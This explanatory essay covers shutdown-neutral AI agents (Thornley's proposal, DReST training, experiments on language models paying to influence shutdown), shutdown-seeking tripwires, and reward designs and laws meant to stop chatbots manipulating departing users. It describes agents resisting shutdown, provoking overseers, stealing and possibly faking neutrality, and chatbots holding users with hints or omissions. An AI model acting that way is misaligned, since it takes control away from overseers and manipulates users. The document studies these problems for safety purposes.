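Thornley proves that a neutral agent never resists shutdown when resisting would leave it worse off for some run length and better off for none. Thornley expects this condition to hold almost always, because resisting uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goal. An exception would be an agent that builds a paperclip factory on top of its off switch because that was the most convenient site. Developers can guard against such accidents by installing several independent switches.

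A harder case resembles the mechanical arm that presses the button after bad luck. Suppose an agent earns $1 at each of its first two steps, and a coin toss decides whether $3 or nothing is available at the third. If the $3 is available, people stop the agent before the third step 80% of the time. If not, they let it continue. Before the toss, the agent could build a robot whose only purpose is to resist shutdown, which would lower the 80% to 20%. Runs that end before the third step are worth $2 with or without the robot. Longer runs are worth $2.50 on average without it and $3.33 with it, because more of them include the $3. If shorter and longer runs get equal weight, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ would pay up to about $0.42 for the robot.

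Thornley acknowledges this problem but expects it to be minor. The agent has to commit itself before the toss, because afterwards it would gain nothing by spending resources to resist. Building the robot may take too many resources, and because the agent doesn't care about being stopped early, it won't spend more to build it secretly. These predictions about real situations are plausible, but the proof does not cover them.

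The proof also does not show that any agents a neutral agent creates will accept shutdown. Thornley points out, however, that the easiest way for an agent to create a helper is to copy itself, and the copy would also be neutral.

### A reward for varying the length

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, describe a way to train such agents, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent faces the same task in a series of rounds and can choose a short or a long run each time. It cannot remember earlier rounds or tell which round it is in. In round i, collecting a coin of value c earns

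λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. The reward for choosing a length shrinks each time the agent repeats it and grows if the agent has neglected it.

Suppose λ is 0.9, a run can have one of two lengths, and the agent always collects all the coins it can, for a total of m. The table shows what it would earn in each of three rounds if the first run were short.

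| Round | Earlier choices | Reward for a short run | Reward for a long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Short | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 3 | Short, short | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 3 | Short, long | 1 | 1 |

An agent that always chooses the short run earns 2.85 in total, while one that picks at random with equal probability earns 3.00 on average. The difference grows with the number of rounds. Over 32 rounds, the totals are 15.9 and 32.7.

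Dividing by m removes the advantage of longer runs. If the agent can collect at most 2 points in a short run and 4 in a long one, collecting the maximum in either earns a reward of 1 before the discount. With the division alone, the agent could choose the same length every time without losing reward, but the discount reduces its reward if it does. The agent must also be unable to remember its earlier choices, because otherwise it could earn slightly more by following a fixed sequence of lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove that, with at least two rounds, a policy that maximises this reward chooses all lengths equally often and collects as much as possible at each.

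The method suits policy-gradient training, for which Orseau and Armstrong had no safely interruptible version. Thornley and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which an agent trained with A2C, a policy-gradient algorithm, learned to resist interruption, while an agent trained with an algorithm related to Q-learning accepted it.

DReST also fits the practice of having a language model attempt each task several times without remembering earlier attempts. But the developer has to know roughly how well an agent could do at each run length, which is easy to calculate for collecting coins on a small grid and much harder for a programming job.

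### Measuring neutrality and usefulness

Thornley and colleagues measure how well an agent satisfies POST with two scores. If P(l) is the probability that the agent chooses length l, its neutrality is the entropy of its choices:

−Σ P(l) · log₂ P(l).

With two lengths, this is 1 if the agent chooses them equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. A split of 79% to 21% scores about 0.74. Its usefulness is

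Σ P(l) × (expected coins at length l) / (most coins possible at length l).

An agent that collects 2 of 2 points in half its runs and 3 of 4 in the other half has a usefulness of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875.

They trained simple agents to collect coins in gridworlds, small maps on which an agent moves one square at a time. Each map has a button that delays the end of the run. On one map, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the button, and only the longer run leaves time to reach the most valuable coin. The agents learned to be useful and neutral, and took little more training than ordinary agents to collect coins effectively. However, each agent learned only one map, so the experiment could not show whether neutrality carries over to new situations.

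To test this, Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and evaluated them on 200 with new layouts. Ordinary agents earned the face value of each coin. The table gives averages over five training runs for two learning algorithms, PPO and A2C.

| Agent | Usefulness on new maps | Neutrality on new maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, PPO | 0.667 | 0 |
| Ordinary, A2C | 0.635 | 0 |
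| DReST, PPO | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| DReST, A2C | 0.742 | 0.769 |

Cullen and colleagues report usefulness gains of 11% for PPO and 18% for A2C. The ordinary agents did better on the training maps, so they seem to have memorised more, and Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from doing the same. These gains don't rule out a loss from neutrality, because an agent that chooses a short run and collects the only coin within reach gets full marks for usefulness, even if a longer run would have brought it ten coins.

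### Language models that can pay to delay shutdown

Cullen and colleagues also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts. Each prompt described a task and offered one good and one bad way to complete it in a short run, and one of each in a long run. Before training, Qwen gave the long options a combined probability of 0.995 and Llama gave them 0.789. After training with DReST, the probabilities on new kinds of task were 0.487 for Qwen and 0.502 for Llama, and both models almost always avoided the bad options.

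Training had covered only choices between guaranteed run lengths. A further 500 prompts tested whether the models would give up score to influence when shutdown happened. Each prompt included an option that a neutral agent would never choose. It made a longer run more likely and raised the expected score, but lowered the score at every length, as resisting did in the paperclip example.

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
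|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where this was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The training therefore had an effect beyond the choices it rewarded, in the direction the theory predicts. If the trained Qwen model always gave its most likely answer, it would almost never influence shutdown. But if it picked answers according to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do, it would still pay to influence shutdown about 30% of the time. In an earlier experiment, the rate at which a smaller Llama model chose to influence a human overseer fell from 91% to 47%.

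Control prompts suggest that the two larger models learned different things. Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when this raised the score at every length, was close to indifferent when it left the score unchanged, and leaned against it when it lowered the score. Llama was reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so raised the score at every length. It may have learned in part to avoid the option itself, which would make it look neutral in the main test for the wrong reason.

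These experiments were much simpler than real deployment. The models made one choice per prompt, and the researchers measured the probability of each answer without having the model act on it. The test prompts stated the scores and the chances of shutdown, which a coding agent would have to estimate for itself. The researchers never asked the models to stop work they had begun. Cullen and colleagues plan to test larger agents on realistic computer tasks. They also want to test whether neutrality holds up better than good goals do in unfamiliar situations, which it must do to serve as a backup when those goals fail.

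### The cost of ignoring the future

Thorstad objects that a longer run is often worth having. In one example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button, which extends it to five. An ordinary agent presses the button to collect more coins, while a DReST agent presses it only half the time. If an agent can collect 1 coin in two steps and 10 in five, the ordinary agent gets 10 and the DReST agent averages 5.5. If five steps are enough to collect 1,000 coins, the DReST agent gives up almost 500 on average, yet both agents have a perfect usefulness score.

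Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that they are better off not paying, whether or not they go to jail. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thorstad calls the lost performance a safety tax and doubts that the evidence for dangerous resistance to shutdown is strong enough to justify it.

Thornley's paper answers part of this objection. The agent chooses randomly in training, where the lengths are certain. In the real world, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ can still invest in the future. Suppose it can earn its user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. If it gives the two possible lengths equal weight, taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests.

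The agent can also protect itself from accidents, because the length of a run depends only on when a shutdown signal arrives. In another example, a rubbish-collecting robot has four steps before shutdown and earns 1 per step. If it crosses a busy road at once, it has a 50% chance of an accident that would leave it with nothing, so crossing at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting for a gap in the traffic uses up one step but is worth 3, so a neutral robot waits.

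The rest of Thorstad's objection stands. A neutral agent won't give up even one coin to postpone a shutdown signal, however much it could achieve with the extra time. This also makes it safe to switch off. People who want it to run for longer can usually just leave it running, so the loss may be small in practice.

A more serious problem is that the threat of shutdown does not deter a neutral agent. Thornley gives the example of an agent that can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and then earns another $100 if people don't shut it down. They shut it down 1% of the time if it works and 99% if it steals. Working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3, but a neutral agent steals because stealing earns $1 more whether or not it is shut down.

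Thornley replies that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to care about the law. This is an advantage over an agent that steals and also resists correction. Shutdown and retraining work well for errors that people notice and can undo, but they come too late for irreversible harm.

### Making shutdown the goal

Another proposal is to make the agent want to be switched off, so that the exit value E is higher than the continuation value C. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops this idea, which Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson had also proposed. Gunter and colleagues point out that an agent that can shut itself down at once is fairly safe but does no useful work. The designers therefore have to keep the off switch out of its reach and either promise to shut it down once it has done a job or give it a second goal to pursue while it cannot shut down.

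Conitzer suggests placing the switch behind a barrier that only a dangerously capable system could get through. For example, the designers could set up a public website that triggers shutdown when anyone visits it, and tell the agent its address. If the agent gained unrestricted access to the internet, its best move would be to visit the site. The agent would therefore have an incentive to set off this tripwire, whereas most tripwires have to catch a system that may be trying to avoid them. The designers would have to foresee every dangerous ability and make the switch reachable through each one.

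The main danger is that the agent may provoke people into stopping it. Thornley and colleagues warn that it might deliberately behave badly, or do serious harm to ensure that nobody could ever turn it back on. Conitzer adds that people could come to depend on an agent that one day reaches the off switch, and that developers might respond to each shutdown by strengthening the barrier until it no longer protects anyone.

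Training an agent to seek shutdown could also fail. The agent has to take steps towards shutdown, and training may reward those steps. Marklund and colleagues point out that the agent might then keep running indefinitely to collect more of that reward.

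## How could a user's departure be scored neutrally?

A recommender or chat assistant gains nothing by preventing or causing a user's departure if the exit value E equals the continuation value C. A designer can make them equal by changing the reward, or can keep the reward and limit what the system can do when a user wants to leave.

Suppose a chatbot earns 1 point for each message a user sends, and a user has asked it how to reset a router. If the user says goodbye, the chatbot can give a plain farewell or hint that it has one more thing to say. Nobody writes again after the plain farewell, but a quarter of users carry on after the hint, sending 4 more messages on average. The hint therefore earns an average of 0.25 × 4 = 1 point more than the farewell.

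The chatbot can also act earlier by leaving the last step out of its instructions, which lowers the chance of a goodbye from 40% to 30%. With the hint available, a goodbye is worth 1 point and carrying on is worth 4, so leaving out the step gains 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 0.3 points.

The table shows what the chatbot would gain under three other designs. For the survey, suppose users rate the conversation 0.80 on average, 0.78 if they got the hint, and 0.70 if the last step was missing.

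| Design | Gain from leaving out the last step | Gain from the hint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point per message | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| Rating in a survey the next day | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| 1 point per message until the goodbye, then a credit of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 point per message, with a fixed reply to a goodbye | +0.4 | Not possible |

### Asking the user later

If a chatbot is scored by a user survey, the number of messages doesn't affect its score, so it gains by keeping a user only if the user then gives a higher rating. The experiments on manipulative farewells suggest that this would seldom happen, since people stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. But De Freitas tells Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are bad at noticing when a chatbot manipulates them by making them curious. Users might not lower their ratings for this tactic, and training would then neither encourage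 nor discourage it.

When the user is asked also matters, because flattery is more likely to win an immediate thumbs up than to convince someone the next day that their router works. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) recalls an update that made the assistant too agreeable. The company withdrew it and says it is working to measure long-term usefulness as well as whether people liked an answer in the moment.

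Many people don't answer surveys, and those who left in anger may be the least likely to. Suppose eight users would rate a chatbot 0.9 and two would rate it 0.2, for an average of 0.76. If the two unhappy users leave for good and the developer averages only the answers received, the score rises to 0.9. Training on this score would reward the chatbot for driving unhappy users away. Counting a missing answer as 0 removes that incentive but rewards the chatbot for pestering people to respond. Estimating missing answers from those of similar users is probably better, although it assumes that the people who answered resemble those who didn't.

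A developer could instead check whether the user's task got done. Once the task is done, nothing the chatbot says at the goodbye can change that score. But a user who leaves halfway through still counts as a failure, so the chatbot would gain by keeping them until the end, like a coding agent that is rewarded only when the tests pass. Many conversations also have no task to check.

For a recommender, the equivalent change is to replace minutes watched with a prediction of whether the viewer will later call the time well spent. Surveys provide much less information here, because one answer may cover an evening in which the system chose a hundred videos, with little indication of which ones the viewer regretted.

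### Crediting the departure

The third design stops counting points when the user says goodbye and gives the chatbot the 4 points it would have been expected to earn if the user had stayed. Bootstrapping compensates in the same way when an episode is cut short, and utility indifference does so at shutdown.

The chatbot has to stop earning points for messages once the user says goodbye. Suppose instead that it received the 4-point credit only if the user actually left, and kept earning a point for each message after the hint. If a quarter of users stayed, and the hint made them send 6 messages instead of 4, the hint would earn an average of 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 4 = 4.5 points, compared with 4 for a plain farewell.

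The credit also has to fit the person leaving. If someone whose router now works would have sent only one more message, a credit of 4 gives the chatbot 3 more points if they leave than if they stay. It would learn to hurry people away when they had little left to ask. The right credit is hard to estimate because nobody observes what a departed user would have done, and the users who stayed are a poor guide.

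Even a correct credit makes the chatbot act as if users never leave, much as utility indifference makes an agent plan as if nobody will press the shutdown button. The chatbot has no reason to avoid annoying people unless annoyed people who stay also write less. It also still gains by making conversations longer. If it pads its explanations so that users need 6 more messages instead of 4, it gains 2 points, whether or not they stay to send them.

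### A fixed reply to a goodbye

Having ordinary software write the goodbye, instead of the learned model, avoids some of the difficulty. The software can check each message for an exit request and reply with the same short goodbye every time. Similarly, a mailing system can send everyone who clicks "unsubscribe" to a page that the learning algorithm cannot alter.

This prevents the hint but does not stop the chatbot from leaving out the last step. Leaving it out now gains the chatbot 0.4 points instead of 0.3, because it can no longer recover part of its loss after a goodbye. A fixed farewell therefore works best alongside a reward that does not depend on the number of messages.

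The software will also make mistakes. A list of phrases like the one De Freitas and colleagues used will miss "my bus is here", and the learned model will answer instead. The software may also end the conversation when someone asks how to stop a dog barking. It would be more serious to send a cheerful farewell to someone whose goodbye means they are about to harm themselves. The software therefore has to check for signs of crisis first, and if it finds them, continuing the conversation may be right.

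### Penalising only unusual absences

A recommender that charges for time away could charge only for the part that exceeds a prediction for that user. If T is the length of the absence and T̂ the prediction, the penalty is

max(0, T − T̂).

RLUR, Kuaishou's system, also uses a prediction, but it divides the length of the absence by that prediction and penalises the result from the first hour. For a user who normally returns after two days, the new penalty is zero if they come back after one or two days and 3 points if they come back after five.

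The limit at zero is essential because without it, subtracting T̂ would lower every penalty for that user by the same amount, and the system would still gain just as much from an earlier return.

Some incentive to shorten normal absences remains, because people's habits vary. Suppose half of a user's absences last one day, half last three, and T̂ is two. The average penalty is 0.5. If the system shortens every absence by half a day, the average penalty falls by 0.25. A penalty on the whole absence would fall by 0.5, so this method halves the incentive in the example.

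Updating the prediction as the user's behaviour changes can also make a bad habit the baseline. If someone has come to open the app every three hours, the predicted gap between visits will be about three hours, so eight hours of sleep will count as five hours too many. If a bored user visits less and less often, the predicted gap grows too, and the score barely penalises the system. Freezing the prediction in the user's first weeks avoids both problems, but then a drop in visits caused by a new baby or a new job looks like dissatisfaction.

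### Keeping exits out of training

A company could also record departures but leave them out of any reward, using them only to decide whether to release a new version. The system would then receive no reward for keeping a particular user. It would also learn more slowly from its failures, because even many angry departures would have no effect until someone examined the figures and changed the training.

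If the company trains twenty versions and always releases the one with the highest retention, it may select a version that happens to make leaving difficult, even though no reward encouraged this. A safer rule would use exit data only to reject versions, for example if more users have to say goodbye twice before the conversation ends. A version that passed would gain no advantage by retaining more people.

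### Ignoring influence through the user

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes the most general method. Part of an agent's environment is "delicate", in the paper's terms, if it is hard to specify what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it, as with a person's political beliefs. The agent maximises the effect of its actions on its reward, except for any effect that passes through the delicate part. To calculate this, the designer replaces the actual state of the delicate part with the state it would have been in after some default action.

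In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short one earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. If the designer treats the person's position as delicate, the calculation assumes that the person is still on the path, so the agent gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short path. The agent responds to changes in whatever is treated as delicate but has no incentive to cause them.

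Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on simulated recommenders that earned a point per click. Users became more interested in whatever topics they saw, and more active when they clicked. The designers treated users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty to the service, because they considered it acceptable to earn loyalty by serving people well. The default could come from a trusted policy, from a rule for how preferences normally change, or from the preferences users started with. All three versions reduced preference drift without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. Loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, so the recommenders kept their incentive to retain users.

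To score departure neutrally, a designer would also have to treat the decision to leave as delicate. In the router example, the calculation would assume a 40% chance of a goodbye whether or not the last step was missing. Both replies would score 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for later messages. This chatbot would still account for people leaving at the usual rate, unlike one that receives a credit for each departure.

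The method needs a good model of the user because, as Farquhar and colleagues explain, experiments alone cannot identify these effects over more than one step. The designer therefore needs a simulator or further assumptions about how people would have behaved. Removing the incentive is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning an agent is unlikely to damage it by accident. In the simulation, even random recommendations caused some drift. Departure probably fails this condition, because a careless chatbot can easily drive people away.

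### Departures as evidence

Suppose the chatbot could also write clearer instructions, which lower the chance of a goodbye from 40% to 30% because a satisfied user trusts it with another question. With a fixed farewell, this gains 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 points, as much as leaving out the last step. Both replies change the score only by changing how many people leave, so a credit for departures cancels both gains and removes the chatbot's incentive to keep users by helping them as well as its incentive to hold them back.

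The main difficulty with full neutrality is that it removes an incentive to fix the faults that make users leave. People who give up on a service because its answers are wrong would presumably want their departure to count against it. A newsletter that loses readers by sending too much mail has a reason to send less, and neutral scoring removes that reason.

A designer can recover some of the information by finding out why people left. The chat window could show an optional question after the farewell, and the developer could subtract points only when the user replies that they did not get what they came for. A goodbye from someone whose router now works would not lower the chatbot's score, so keeping that person online would no longer improve it. However, few people may answer, and the chatbot could still try to influence the answers.

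Scoring a user's departure neutrally requires data that distinguish people who stayed because they were satisfied from people who stayed because they were still waiting for the answer. Without that distinction, a second model trained to predict from each reply whether the user will leave would learn that fewer people leave after incomplete instructions. If the chatbot were rewarded when that model predicted the user was unlikely to leave, it would learn to write incomplete instructions.

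No single method seems sufficient, but some work well together. Surveying users later gives the chatbot no reason to hold back the last step. A fixed farewell helps when users don't notice manipulation and so don't mark it down. Exit figures, if the company uses them only to reject bad releases, can reveal problems the survey misses because unhappy users didn't answer it.

### What companies and laws require

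OpenAI's statement describes something close to this combination. The company says it gives more weight to whether people leave "having done what you came for" than to time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a good sign. But it also considers whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, and expects those it helps to keep subscribing. The statement covers how OpenAI judges its product, but does not specify the reward used in training or how much return visits influence which model the company releases.

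China's rules on human-like interactive services come closer to regulating an objective. They took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that imitate a personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, but not ordinary customer service or work assistants. According to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation of the full text, providers may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users psychologically or induce dependence. A reward for quick return visits could train a chatbot to induce dependence even if nobody had named that as a goal. Providers must assess the safety of their services, and the required topics include usage time and the handling of training data, but they do not include the reward.

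The Chinese rules are stricter about the exit itself. When a user asks to leave by keyword, voice or an on-screen control, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. In effect, the law requires something like the fixed farewell, and the ban on obstruction appears to cover hinting at one more thing as well as pleading with the user to stay. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) quotes a law school dean, Chen Liang, who expects the rules to move companies away from maximising engagement.

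California regulates what chatbots do, mainly to protect children. Its first companion-chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025), requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. It contains nothing about goodbyes or training. A second law, *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026), signed on 10 September 2026, removes that duty and introduces stricter ones from July 2027. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks or suggesting that a child needs to return frequently. Unless a parent changes the settings, push notifications are off and a child can chat for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day.

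The time limits affect the incentive indirectly, without changing the reward, because a chatbot can gain very little by delaying a goodbye in the last minute of the hour. The removal of the older three-hour reminder has no delayed start date, so on California's usual timetable that reminder would lapse in January 2027, six months before its replacement begins.

Oregon and Washington have laws on how chatbots may respond when a user tries to leave, and both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Oregon's law bars a chatbot from simulating emotional distress when a minor wants to end the conversation, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). Washington's law has a broader rule for minors, which the law firm Hunton says covers simulated distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the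 user wants to stop chatting, chat less or delete the account.

These rules target the replies that angered people in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments. The most effective tactic, hinting at one more thing, simulates none of the listed emotions, so a company that removed only those emotions would leave it in place. A court might still decide that Washington's broader ban on manipulative techniques covers the hint.

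Other laws concern the interface. A California law in force since January 2026 bars social media companies from using manipulative design to make deleting an account harder, according to EPIC, a privacy organisation. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that another requires platforms either to remove features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for users under 16 or to keep those users off. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that this second law defines addictive features so broadly that it amounts to a ban on social media for under-16s.

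The European Union's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. It allows the European Commission to issue guidance on specific practices, including making a service harder to leave than to join. The ban applies whether a person or a learning system chose the layout, but it does not govern the system's reward. Private conversations with a chatbot may fall outside the ban, because the Act defines online platforms as services that spread users' information to the public.

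If a law bans certain replies but the reward still favours longer conversations, training will favour permitted replies that also prolong them. Williams and colleagues saw a similar shift when they filtered harmful conversations out of their chatbot's training data. California's second law could reveal such incentives because it requires independent audits from 2029 and gives auditors access to the documents they reasonably need, though it does not explicitly require them to examine the training reward. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, which probably excludes most of the companion apps that sent users pleas to stay.
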